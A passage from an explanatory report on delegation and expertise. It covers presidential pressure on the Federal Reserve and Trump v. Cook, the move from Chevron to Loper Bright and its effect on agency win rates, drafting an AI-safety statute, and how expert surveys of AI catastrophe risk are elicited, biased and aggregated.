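Not every meeting involves pressure, so Drechsel relied on the well-documented case of late 1971, when Nixon pushed the chairman, Arthur Burns, to loosen policy before an election. He assumed that pressure caused the unusual number of contacts in that period, and used this to identify similar pressure at other times. He estimated that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, sustained for six months, eventually raised prices by about 8% without raising output. This matches Barro and Gordon's model, in which the public foresees the attempt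 to raise output, so the only result is inflation. The size of the estimate depends heavily on how Drechsel interprets the Nixon years.

Public pressure affects markets too. In *Threats to Central Bank Independence*, Bianchi, Gómez-Cram and colleagues (2023) measured market prices just before and after Donald Trump's tweets criticising the Federal Reserve. On average, investors expected lower interest rates after a tweet, especially for dates further in the future, so they evidently thought the criticism might sway the Fed.

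Turkey is an extreme case. President Erdoğan dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021. From September 2021 to February 2023, the central bank cut its main interest rate from 19% to 8.5%, and annual inflation passed 85% in October 2022. Rising energy prices and a falling currency contributed to the inflation, but few central banks have cut rates while inflation was so high.

### The attempt to remove a Federal Reserve governor

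The Federal Reserve's seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the President may remove them only "for cause". They set interest rates together with representatives of the regional reserve banks. In August 2025, the President directly tested this legal protection by trying to fire a governor, which no president had done in the institution's 111 years.

On 20 August 2025, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, William Pulte, publicly accused Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, of committing mortgage fraud in 2021, before she joined the board. Trump, who wanted lower interest rates, called for her resignation within half an hour and told her five days later that he was firing her. Cook denied the accusation and sued. A district court ordered that she stay in office while the case continued, and an appeals court left that order in place.

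On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court also refused to lift the order, by 5 votes to 4. It rejected the government's argument that courts cannot review the President's reasons. It held that the protection is constitutional, and that a governor must receive notice of the charges and a chance to answer them before removal, which Cook had not received. The same day, the Court announced a rule that presidents may remove senior executive officers at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Federal Reserve as the only exception to that rule so far.

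The Court said that the threshold for sufficient cause is substantial and depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to a governor's duties. It did not decide whether Cook's alleged conduct would meet that threshold.

Part of the Court's reasoning resembles Lohmann's model, in which the threat of being overruled is enough to change a central banker's decisions. The majority argued that if any alleged misstep could be a pretext for dismissal, governors would know it, and this would affect how they voted. A count of dismissals therefore understates a president's influence. For the same reason, it matters that Cook kept her seat during the lawsuit. If a fired governor had to leave at once and could win only back pay years later, an unlawful dismissal would still change the votes on interest rates.

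So far the pressure has not produced the policy Trump wanted. In June 2026, with his choice Kevin Warsh as the new chair, the committee that sets interest rates voted 12–0 against his demand for a cut (Kuttner, 2026, *Kevin Warsh Decides Not to Be Trump’s Toady*). Cook has one of the twelve votes, so removing her alone would not change the outcome. According to *Who really controls the Fed board?* (Williams, 2026), the previous chair, Jerome Powell, decided to stay on the board as an ordinary governor, which left the President one fewer seat to fill. A president who wants to control interest rates has to replace several people with protected terms, which is much harder than overruling a single official.

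However, presidents can pressure central bankers without removing them. Earlier in 2026, the Justice Department tried to investigate Powell over his testimony about a building renovation. A judge threw out the subpoenas, and the case was later dropped (Rugaber 2026, *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*).

In a footnote to the Supreme Court's decision, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that nothing prevented Trump from trying again to fire Cook if she received proper notice and an opportunity to respond. According to *Trump tries again to fire Fed governor Lisa Cook* (Tucker and Wiseman, 2026), the White House sent Cook a letter in August 2026 that largely repeated the old allegations and gave her until 26 August to answer them.

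In October Trump set up a "committee of inquiry" to recommend whether there was cause to remove Cook. According to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026), its three members are Trump's chief economic adviser, his choice for labour secretary and another agency head he had appointed. A hearing before people who answer to the President may meet the requirement for a process but do little to restrain him, so the protection against removal will depend mostly on how strictly the courts define cause.

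In November, Cook's lawyers said she would not take part under the committee's current terms, calling the panel a façade for a decision already made. The committee had warned that it might draw adverse conclusions from her absence. Meanwhile, both sides asked the district judge to pause the lawsuit, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026). In early December 2026, Cook was still a governor, and the hearing had been moved from 5 November to 14 December, according to EconoTimes' *Cook’s Lawyer Says She Will Skip White House Hearing Under Current Terms* (2026).

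The Senate is a further barrier because it must confirm any replacement. After the Democrats won the November elections, Irwin (2026), in *Trump can't pack the Fed board with allies now*, expected the new Senate to block nominees it considered too close to the administration. This barrier depends on who wins elections, because a Senate that agreed with the President would make it much easier to turn a vacancy into a vote for lower rates.

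Congress could also end the arrangement. The Congressional Research Service notes that it could remove the "for cause" protection from the statute. Congress let the charter of the First Bank of the United States expire in 1811, and Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of the Second Bank's charter in 1832. Both banks needed a new law to survive, so their opponents only had to block a bill. Congress made the Federal Reserve banks' charters permanent in 1927, so opponents would have to pass a law to abolish the Federal Reserve or end its independence.

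## Court decisions: US agencies after the end of Chevron deference

Congress lets the Federal Reserve set interest rates, a term with a clear meaning, but most agencies have to apply laws with vaguer wording. For example, Congress might tell an agency to prevent "unreasonable" risks without saying which risks are unreasonable. The agency interprets the law first because it has to apply it. Anyone harmed by that interpretation can sue, and a court then reviews it.

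Congress is the decision-maker, and the agency is the expert, with aims of its own. The court enforces the terms of the delegation. The agency's real discretion depends on deference, which is how far judges will accept the agency's reading of a statute when they would have chosen a different one.

### From Chevron to Loper Bright

For forty years, the leading case on deference was *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). The Clean Air Act required permits for new or modified "stationary sources" of pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let states count a whole plant as one source, so a company could avoid a permit by offsetting higher emissions from one machine with lower emissions from another. The Supreme Court upheld this reading with a two-step test. A judge first asked whether Congress had settled the question. If the law was silent or ambiguous, the judge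 had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency.

Chevron deference resembled limited delegation. The reasonable readings of a statute were the permitted options, the agency chose the one it preferred, and the court checked only that its choice was among them.

An older case, *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), treats the agency's reading as advice. Courts give the reading more weight if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent with the agency's other statements. This advice differs from cheap talk because the agency has to give reasons, which its opponents can attack.

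In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* by six votes to three, in a dispute over whether fishing companies had to pay for observers on their boats. Judges must now decide for themselves what a law means, though they may still consult the agency's view, as in *Skidmore*. Earlier decisions that upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron* remain in force.

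Chief Justice John Roberts based the ruling on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, under which courts decide "all relevant questions of law". The Act requires judges to defer to agencies on policy and on findings of fact, but has no similar provision for questions of law. Roberts also denied that a vague law is a delegation, since Congress may have been vague by accident. He added that nobody had found a workable definition of "ambiguous", so judges could not agree on when to defer.

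He also objected that Chevron let agencies keep changing their readings, which hurt people who had relied on the old ones. But Lisa Schultz Bressman and Kevin Stack found that agencies rarely reversed a reading once a court had upheld it under Chevron, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *The Myth of Regulatory Whiplash*. This finding weakens the objection but not the argument from the 1946 Act.

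#### The dispute over technical questions

In her dissent, Justice Elena Kagan gave examples of the questions that judges must now answer. When does a chain of amino acids count as a "protein" under the law on biological drugs? Is a population of western gray squirrels in Washington State "distinct" if it lives apart from the others but has similar genes? How much aircraft noise is consistent with the "natural quiet" of the Grand Canyon? She argued that such words have several reasonable meanings, and that choosing among them takes scientific knowledge or a policy judgment more than legal skill.

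The justices disagreed partly about who the expert is. Roberts wrote that agencies have no special competence in resolving ambiguities in laws, whereas courts do. On technical matters, he thought judges could learn what they needed from the agency without having to obey it.

Roberts thought advice was enough. In the simplest theory, a biased adviser reveals little, which suggests that it isn't. But advice is more informative in a lawsuit, because the agency faces an opponent who usually wants the opposite result and both sides argue from a written record that the judge can check.

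Another problem is that Roberts treats a law as having a single best meaning, fixed when Congress passes it. Suppose Congress wants a safety rule whose strictness equals the danger, as in the regulator's example, but the law requires only an "adequate" rule. Judges would accept any strictness from 0.3 to 0.6 as a reasonable reading. Under Chevron, an agency with a bias of 0.1 chooses from that range, and Congress's average loss is 0.033. If a court instead rules that "adequate" always means 0.45, the rule no longer responds to the danger, and the average loss rises to 0.086. The fixed meaning is better for Congress only if the agency's bias is above about 0.48.

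A court could be less rigid by holding that "adequate" means as strict as the danger requires and letting the agency measure the danger.

### What courts still leave to agencies

Congress can still give an agency discretion after Loper Bright. The Supreme Court said Congress can do this by expressly letting an agency define a term, telling it to fill in the details of a scheme, or using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". As an example of the first, the Court cited a law that requires nuclear companies to report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", a term the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines by regulation. When Congress has given an agency discretion, judges check that the agency stayed within its limits and gave sensible reasons.

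A general power to make rules is probably not enough for courts to defer to an agency. A panelist quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami* said the law must also give the agency some degree of discretion.

Judges must still defer to agencies on facts and predictions. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned a federal board's approval of an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of a basin in Utah. An appeals court threw out the approval because the board's environmental report, which ran to more than 3,600 pages, said too little about the extra drilling and refining that the railway might cause. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It said that judges decide for themselves what a law means, but must give substantial deference to an agency's choices about how far to investigate and what to predict.

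An agency therefore has an incentive to present its decisions as findings of fact, and its opponents to present them as interpretations of law. For example, the agency is safer saying "this model helps attackers" than "the word 'hazard' includes models that help attackers".

### How often agencies win

Barnett and Walker (2017), in *Chevron in the Circuit Courts*, examined 1,558 agency interpretations of statutes that federal appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013. Agencies won 77.4% of the time when the court applied Chevron, 56.0% under Skidmore and 38.5% when judges decided without deferring to the agency. William Eskridge and Lauren Baer found smaller differences in an earlier study of the Supreme Court, where the rates were 76.2%, 73.5% and 66.0%, in the same order.

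Judges partly chose which test to apply, so these figures don't show how much deference helped an agency. In Barnett and Walker's data, agencies won 93.8% of the cases that reached Chevron's second step and 39.0% of those that ended at the first. A judge reached the second step only after finding the law unclear, so a judge who disliked the agency's reading could rule against it at the first step by finding that the law was clear and that the agency had misread it.

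Stiglitz (2026), in *Deference Realities*, avoided this problem by using language models to find about 28,000 cases since 1875 on agencies' readings of the law, whether or not the judges cited Chevron. Agencies won about 60% of the time in the appeals courts before 1937, between 1937 and Chevron, and under Chevron. Comparing the years around 1984, Stiglitz could rule out a change of 5 percentage points or more in all but one of his estimates for those courts. Two appeals courts chosen at random would be expected to differ by about 5 points. Any random errors the models made in classifying wins and losses would make a real change look smaller than it was.

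#### Why a steady win rate can hide a real change

Agencies may also adopt bolder readings of statutes when they expect deference. Stiglitz models this by letting the agency choose a boldness x between 0 and 1. The agency's payoff is x if the court accepts the reading and 0 otherwise. Each judge accepts readings up to some limit, and these limits are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the agency wins with probability 1 − x. It does best by choosing x = 0.5, which wins half the time.

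Now suppose deference makes every judge accept readings up to 0.2 beyond the usual limit. The agency's expected payoff becomes

x(1.2 − x)

which is highest when x = 0.6. The agency then wins 60% of the time, whereas it would have won 70% if it had kept its old reading. Half of the benefit of deference goes into bolder readings and never appears in the win rate. There is some direct evidence of this behaviour. Barnett and Walker cite a survey of 128 officials who draft rules, which gave some support to the idea that agencies read laws more aggressively when they expect Chevron to apply.

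The same model implies that early counts after Loper Bright will exaggerate its lasting effect on win rates. At first, agencies have to defend readings they adopted when they expected deference. A reading with a boldness of 0.6 wins only 40% of the time without deference. Once agencies return to 0.5, they win 50% again. The lasting change is that agencies adopt less bold readings, which a count of court cases would not show.

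#### Decisions since Loper Bright

Craig (2025), in *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, reviewed federal decisions that cited the ruling in its first six months. In direct challenges to new rules, courts blocked the rule, struck it down or sent it back to the agency in 31 of 37 decisions (84%). They upheld agency orders, such as permits and enforcement actions, in 54 cases and rejected them at least partly in 22. Rules are more likely than orders to take a law in a new direction, which may explain some of the difference. But several decisions could concern the same rule, and Craig thinks many of the rules would have been vulnerable under Chevron too.

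In *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, Goodwin and Holm (2026) sorted 91 cases from the first 14 months by how the court resolved the question.

| How the court resolved the question | Cases | Agency wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier decision had settled the meaning | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| The law was unambiguous | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| The law gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 | 89% |
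| The law was ambiguous and the court chose the best reading | 49 | 27 | 55% |
| All cases | 91 | 52 | 57% |

Agencies did far better when the court found that Congress had given them discretion. This is the best available evidence on the value of express wording, but it is weak because there were only 18 such cases, and a judge who agrees with an agency may be more likely to find that it has discretion.

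The agency's advice seems to have made little difference. Courts chose the best reading of an ambiguous law in 49 cases. Judges considered some of the Skidmore factors in 15 of these, and the agency won 8 (53%). It won 19 of the other 34 (56%). However, judges may turn to Skidmore mostly in hard cases, and a few used an agency's inconsistency against it.

Goodwin and Holm, who work for a group that supports regulation, contrast the overall 57% with rates above 70% under Chevron. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a group on the other side, replied in *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) that the ruling was meant to bring about such a fall. Government lawyers doubt that the rate has fallen much. A Justice Department official told the panel covered by Thomson Reuters that win rates were "pretty consistent". Lucero's *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says* (January 2026)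 reported that the department had made a similar assessment of appeals court decisions.

The disagreement depends partly on the baseline. Barnett and Walker found that agencies won 71% of cases overall, but they counted only cases that mentioned Chevron. In Stiglitz's wider set, agencies' long-run average win rate in appeals courts is 58%, almost the same as the rate since Loper Bright. Stiglitz suggests that judges have too little time to study most laws afresh, so they tend to accept the agency's reading whatever the official test, and that they can reach the result they want under any test in the few cases they care about.

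### Limits on what Congress can hand over

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to make a decision of vast economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the EPA could not use its general authority over power-plant emissions to shift the country's electricity generation away from coal. The Court also blocked a rule that would have required about 84 million workers to get vaccinated or tested regularly, and a plan to cancel about $430 billion in student debt.

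In her Loper Bright dissent, Kagan described these cases as the Supreme Court replacing agencies' judgment with its own. One can also see the doctrine as preventing an agency from using a small delegation to make a decision Congress meant to keep. The drawback is that an agency may be unable to use an old law against a large new danger. Craig raises a similar concern about Loper Bright and agencies that apply twentieth-century laws to new problems.

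Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give away its power to make laws. In practice, this means that when Congress delegates a decision to an agency, it has to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has rarely found that a law fails this test. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service. Telecommunications companies pay into the fund, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decides how much. Opponents of the fund argued for a stricter test that would require Congress to set a numerical limit on the charges.

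The Court rejected this argument by 6 votes to 3. Congress had told the FCC to raise a "sufficient" amount for purposes described in the law, and the Court held that this word sets both a minimum and a maximum. The Court also allowed a private company to calculate how much money the fund needs, because the company only advises and the FCC decides.

In the earlier theory, a numerical cap often helps Congress control a biased agency. After this ruling, Congress may still set a cap but does not have to. It must say what the agency's power is for, and if the power is large, the major questions doctrine requires Congress to grant it clearly.

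### Who controls the agency

Congress could once also influence an agency's aims by putting a commission in charge and giving its members the "for cause" protection from removal that Federal Reserve governors still have. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this protection is unconstitutional for members of the Federal Trade Commission, overruling a 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*. The majority reasoned that anyone who uses executive power must answer to the President, and that this power includes making binding rules, judging cases within the agency and suing in the government's name.

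The President can probably now remove members of dozens of other commissions at will too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Court did not decide how the ruling affects some specialised courts and officials below the top level.

When Congress delegated decisions to commissions in many existing laws, it expected the commissions' biases. After the ruling, it may get the President's bias instead, which can change every four years. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, and the dissenters both suggested that Congress might never have granted such broad powers without the protection. Gorsuch noted that taking the powers back would probably require enough votes to override a veto.

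If a new AI commission had binding powers over companies, the President could probably dismiss its members at will. Members of a commission that only published advice might still be protected from such dismissal, because the commission would not be enforcing anything against private parties, but the Court did not define where executive power ends.

Congress can still make it harder for a President to control a commission. The Congressional Research Service mentions requiring a minimum number of members for any decision, or a supermajority vote that would need support from the minority party. The President could dismiss members who disagreed, but would need the Senate to confirm their successors. Until then, the commission might be unable to act, which would be dangerous in an emergency.

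### Two ways to write an AI law

Suppose Congress wants an agency to stop companies from releasing dangerous AI models. It could pass a short law:

> No developer may release an AI model that poses an unreasonable risk to public safety. The Agency may make rules to carry out this Act.

Or it could pass a longer one:

> The Agency shall define "covered model" by regulation. It shall prescribe tests for covered models. For each test, it shall set the result above which a developer may not release the model, at the level the Agency judges necessary to prevent mass casualties.

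The agency issues the same rule under either law. The rule covers every model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and it bans the release of any model that breaks into more than two of ten simulated hospital networks. A developer whose model broke into three networks sues.

Under the short law, the developer can point out that Congress did not mention computing power or test scores. The judges must first decide, without deferring to the agency, whether "unreasonable risk" gives it any discretion. The agency would cite Loper Bright, which lists "reasonable" among the words that can leave an agency flexibility. The developer would reply that this law uses the word to restrict companies and gives the agency only a general power to make rules. If the developer wins this point, the judges decide for themselves how much risk is unreasonable, and the agency's view is only advice.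 The developer could also raise the major questions doctrine, because a rule that keeps the largest AI companies from releasing their products has great economic significance.

The longer law resembles the nuclear safety provision that the Supreme Court cited with approval. The judges would ask whether the agency stayed within its powers and explained its choices.

| Question in the lawsuit | Short law ("unreasonable risk") | Longer law (express powers) |
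|---|---|---|
| May the agency decide which models to cover by computing power? | The court decides afresh | The agency decides, with reasons |
| Is breaking into three of ten networks too dangerous? | The court decides afresh, unless it finds that "unreasonable" gives the agency discretion | The agency decides, with reasons |
| Did the model really break into three networks? | The agency's finding stands if the evidence supports it | The agency's finding stands if the evidence supports it |
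| Has a company "released" a model that only its own staff use? | The court decides afresh | The court decides afresh |

The last row shows a gap in the longer law. Congress let the agency define "covered model" but not "release", so judges would decide what "release" means, along with "mass casualties". An agency that wanted to regulate models used only inside a company could therefore lose in court even under the longer law. Congress could prevent this by defining "release" itself or letting the agency define it.

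Even if the agency had express powers, a court could still strike down its rule if it could not explain why it chose two networks and not five, or why breaking into a simulated hospital predicts real deaths. The longer law also gives more power to whoever controls the agency, which after Slaughter is probably the President. A new administration could raise or lower the thresholds, but it would have to issue a new rule and give reasons for the change.

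Congress could limit such swings by allowing the agency to set the computing threshold only between, say, 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ operations. But if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with 10²⁴ operations, the agency could not lower the threshold to cover them until Congress changed the law.

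## Surveys: what asking experts for probabilities of AI catastrophe yields

Before letting an agency set thresholds for AI models, a government may want to know how likely an AI catastrophe is. It can ask experts for probabilities and keep the decision for itself, but their answers will differ enormously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability at 99%, with the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. The government then has to decide whom to believe or how to combine the answers.

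### Two early exercises

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results. Each respondent got one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first was about future AI advances in general. The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high answers. The second was only about disasters caused by humans' inability to control AI, and the median was 10%. The third was the same as the first but covered only the next 100 years, and the median was again 5%.

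The other exercise was a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster 1%. The two groups disagreed most about extinction caused by AI, for which the median was 3% among specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters.

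The institute paid participants for persuading others, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. The format may be part of the reason. One participant recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply to a comment, and another wanted to set up calls. Brandts and Cooper's experiment also suggests that free conversation works better than restricted messages.

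In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. In its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the concerned group gave a median probability of 20% for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%.

### What experts say now

Since 2025 the institute has run monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other specialists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) presents the project as a way to map the full range of opinion. In May and June 2026, the institute asked for the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. It asked for separate answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches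 or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If an expert gave the figures for 2100, considered only these two scenarios, and thought rapid progress more than 25% likely, they would put the overall risk above 4%. Much of the disagreement about catastrophe may therefore come from disagreement about how fast AI will progress.

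Experts' and superforecasters' estimates are closer for smaller disasters. For an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median expert gave a probability of 62% and the median superforecaster 70%.

New evidence may narrow the gap more than discussion did. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute compared answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave nine months apart. They rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap by about half. But people can agree on how important AI will be and still disagree about how dangerous it is.

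### How wording changes the answers

In the AI Impacts survey, the median answer was higher for the question about losing control of AI than for the question about AI in general. The general question should have a median at least as high, since losing control is only one way AI could cause the disaster. Different people answered each version, so no one contradicted themselves, but the difference suggests that a typical answer of 5% or 10% is a rough impression.

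The tournament's organisers found a far larger effect among the public. When they asked 912 college graduates for the probability of extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up, they gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before asking for an answer in the form "1 in X". The estimates fell by a factor of almost a million. Someone who thinks extinction is "very unlikely" may write 1% when asked for a percentage and one in a million when asked for odds.

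Experts may be less susceptible. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey argues that a researcher who believed the chance was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. It also says that researchers who have thought hard about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers. These arguments are reasonable, but a direct test on AI researchers would be more convincing.

The surveys also ask about different outcomes. "Severe disempowerment" could mean many things short of extinction, and AI Impacts says it is unclear how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. The 2026 panel's question defines the outcome by the number of deaths, so its results are not directly comparable.

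A forecast of catastrophe depends partly on what the forecaster expects governments to do. Some members of the 2026 panel expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures before a tenth of humanity had died. If a government relaxes because these experts gave a low probability, it may not take the protective measures they were assuming. It should instead ask experts how likely a catastrophe would be if it did nothing, and how likely under each policy it is considering.

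### Who replies

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. The median answer was 50% before the event and 70% afterwards. People who attend an event about AI risk are likely to be worried about it already, and the wording and answer options also differed from the original. The selection is obvious in this audience, but it would be harder to spot in a survey where it was milder.

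In the 2022 tournament, about 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members see AI as a threat to humanity's survival. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The gap between the two groups' estimates may therefore partly reflect who took part and who stayed.

AI Impacts did more to avoid this problem. Its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and it paid people to respond, which about 15% did. The median was still 5% among those who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which answers the charge that activists swamped the survey. But the respondents may not be experts on catastrophe, since someone can be excellent at building AI systems and have hardly thought about how those systems might fail. *Why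 do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts had limited exposure to basic ideas in AI safety.

### Why bias and honest disagreement look the same

An expert who reports a 25% chance of catastrophe may have started at 10% and then seen evidence that tripled the odds. A colleague who started at 1% and saw the same evidence would honestly report 2.9%. A third expert may believe 10% but report 25% in the hope of getting stricter rules. The government cannot tell the first expert from the third, and it may wrongly suspect the second of playing down the danger.

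The government could check weather forecasters by comparing a few hundred predictions with what happened, but an AI catastrophe happens at most once. Suppose one expert says there is a 10% chance of one by 2100, another says 1%, and the century passes safely. The first expert gave that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99%, so the evidence favours the second by only 1.1 to 1. It would take 32 such centuries to favour the second by 20 to 1. If the catastrophe happens, the government learns more, but too late. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*) likewise warn that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to a subject where feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. Scoring rules are of little use here for the same reason.

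Scoring short-range forecasts has not settled whether to trust experts or superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared 38 of the 2022 forecasts with events up to mid-2025. The two groups did equally well overall, and both underestimated AI progress. Short-range results may still help in judging forecasts of AI timelines. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores for 2025. But someone who correctly predicts how fast AI improves can still be wrong about whether it will kill people.

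Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the tournament participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried other people were. One explanation is that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by the outcome, which would be an error of judgment rather than a bias. Deliberate exaggeration or an honest belief that the danger will arrive late could produce the same pattern.

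Asking experts which policy they want does not solve the problem. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. They have good reason to want this if they think the risk is high, but wanting it also gives them a reason to say the risk is high.

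A government that suspects an expert of bias also can't reliably tell from the expert's job which way to correct the estimate. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes the head of alignment science at Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Shendruk objects that such figures sound scientific but have no data behind them. A safety researcher at an AI company might gain from public alarm, which makes safety work seem more important, or lose from it if regulation hurts the company.

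### Turning five answers into one

Suppose a government will restrict a class of AI models if experts' combined probability of catastrophe is above 4%. Five experts honestly answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 30%. The median is 5% and the mean is 9.2%, so either would lead to a restriction.

Another common method is to average the log-odds. It converts each probability p to the logarithm of its odds, averages the results and converts the average back:

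L = average of ln[p/(1 − p)], and combined probability = 1/(1 + e^(−L))

Here L is about −3.50, which corresponds to a probability of 2.9%, so the government does not act. The choice of method has determined the policy even though no expert has exaggerated. The next table shows what happens when one expert misreports and the other four stay honest.

| Who misreports | Median | Mean | Average of log-odds |
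|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5% | 9.2% | 2.9% |
| The 30% expert says 90% | 5% | 21.2% | 5.3% |
| The 1% expert says 20% | 10% | 13.0% | 5.4% |
| The 10% expert says 1% | 1% | 7.4% | 1.8% |
| The 0.1% expert says 0.0001% | 5% | 9.2% | 0.8% |

The mean is very sensitive to high answers. With five experts and a threshold of 4%, anyone who says more than 20% triggers the restriction, even if the other four say zero. Low answers have little effect, because an expert who changes 0.1% to zero lowers the mean by only 0.02 percentage points.

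Averaging log-odds gives much more weight to very low answers. The 30% expert would have to claim more than 68% to trigger the restriction, which might look suspicious. An expert on the other side can greatly lower the combined estimate by changing one in a thousand to one in a million, and few readers would find that odd. A single answer of zero makes the combined probability zero, whatever the other experts say. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the 2022 tournament, had to leave out the zeros for this reason. Superforecasters, the more sceptical group, gave most of the zeros, so leaving them out raises that group's combined estimate.

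The median is the hardest of the three to manipulate. An expert above it cannot raise it by giving a higher answer, and one misreported answer can move it only as far as the next answer up or down. But in a panel of five, the next answer may be far away. If the expert who believes 10% claims to believe 1%, the median falls from 5% to 1% and the government does not act.

In a survey of a thousand people, one answer hardly affects the median, but a bias shared by many respondents does. If a tenth of the respondents would honestly answer below the median but all give very high answers instead, the median rises to what would have been the 60th percentile.

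An anonymous respondent to an academic survey has little to gain from exaggerating. That would change if the government announced that a median probability of catastrophe above 4% in next year's survey would trigger restrictions on AI models, so earlier surveys would be a poor guide to how honestly experts answered the new one.

### What surveys do well

Surveys can show a government that a view it had dismissed is common. AI Impacts points out that its results disprove what people used to say, that nobody who worked in AI worried about extinction. A median estimate of 5% shows that the worry is common even if the true risk is far from 5%.

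The spread of answers is often more useful than any average. A minister who sees the answers of all five experts above can ask the 0.1% expert and the 30% expert why their answers differ, and might find that one expects much slower progress than the other. Evidence about the speed of progress will arrive within a few years.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the main assessment that governments have commissioned, also cautions that experts' views vary widely on the chance that AI systems escape human control (Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*). More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated members of its advisory panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The experts had full discretion over the text, but the report makes no specific policy recommendations (Australian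 Department of Industry, *International AI safety report 2026*, 2025), so governments receive the evidence and make the whole decision themselves.

Outsiders can also catch mistakes in a published survey, which they can't do when a minister privately asks one trusted adviser for a number. After the Forecasting Research Institute launched its expert panel, readers noticed that the report described the answers to one question as ordinary probabilities, although the question had asked panellists to predict the panel's own later verdict. The institute corrected both the report and its announcement, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

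## Case evidence: which AI bodies advise and which can bind

Governments have set up bodies to test AI models. Some have binding powers, meaning legal authority to compel access to a model, order changes to it, restrict its release or fine its developer. Others can only publish their findings or pass them to ministers.

In the regulator's example, the institute knew how dangerous the product was. A real institute has to learn much of this from the developer, which knows its own model best and may lose money if the release is delayed. A body that can't demand access may therefore know too little to serve as an expert, however much the government lets it decide.

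### Britain: expertise without legal powers

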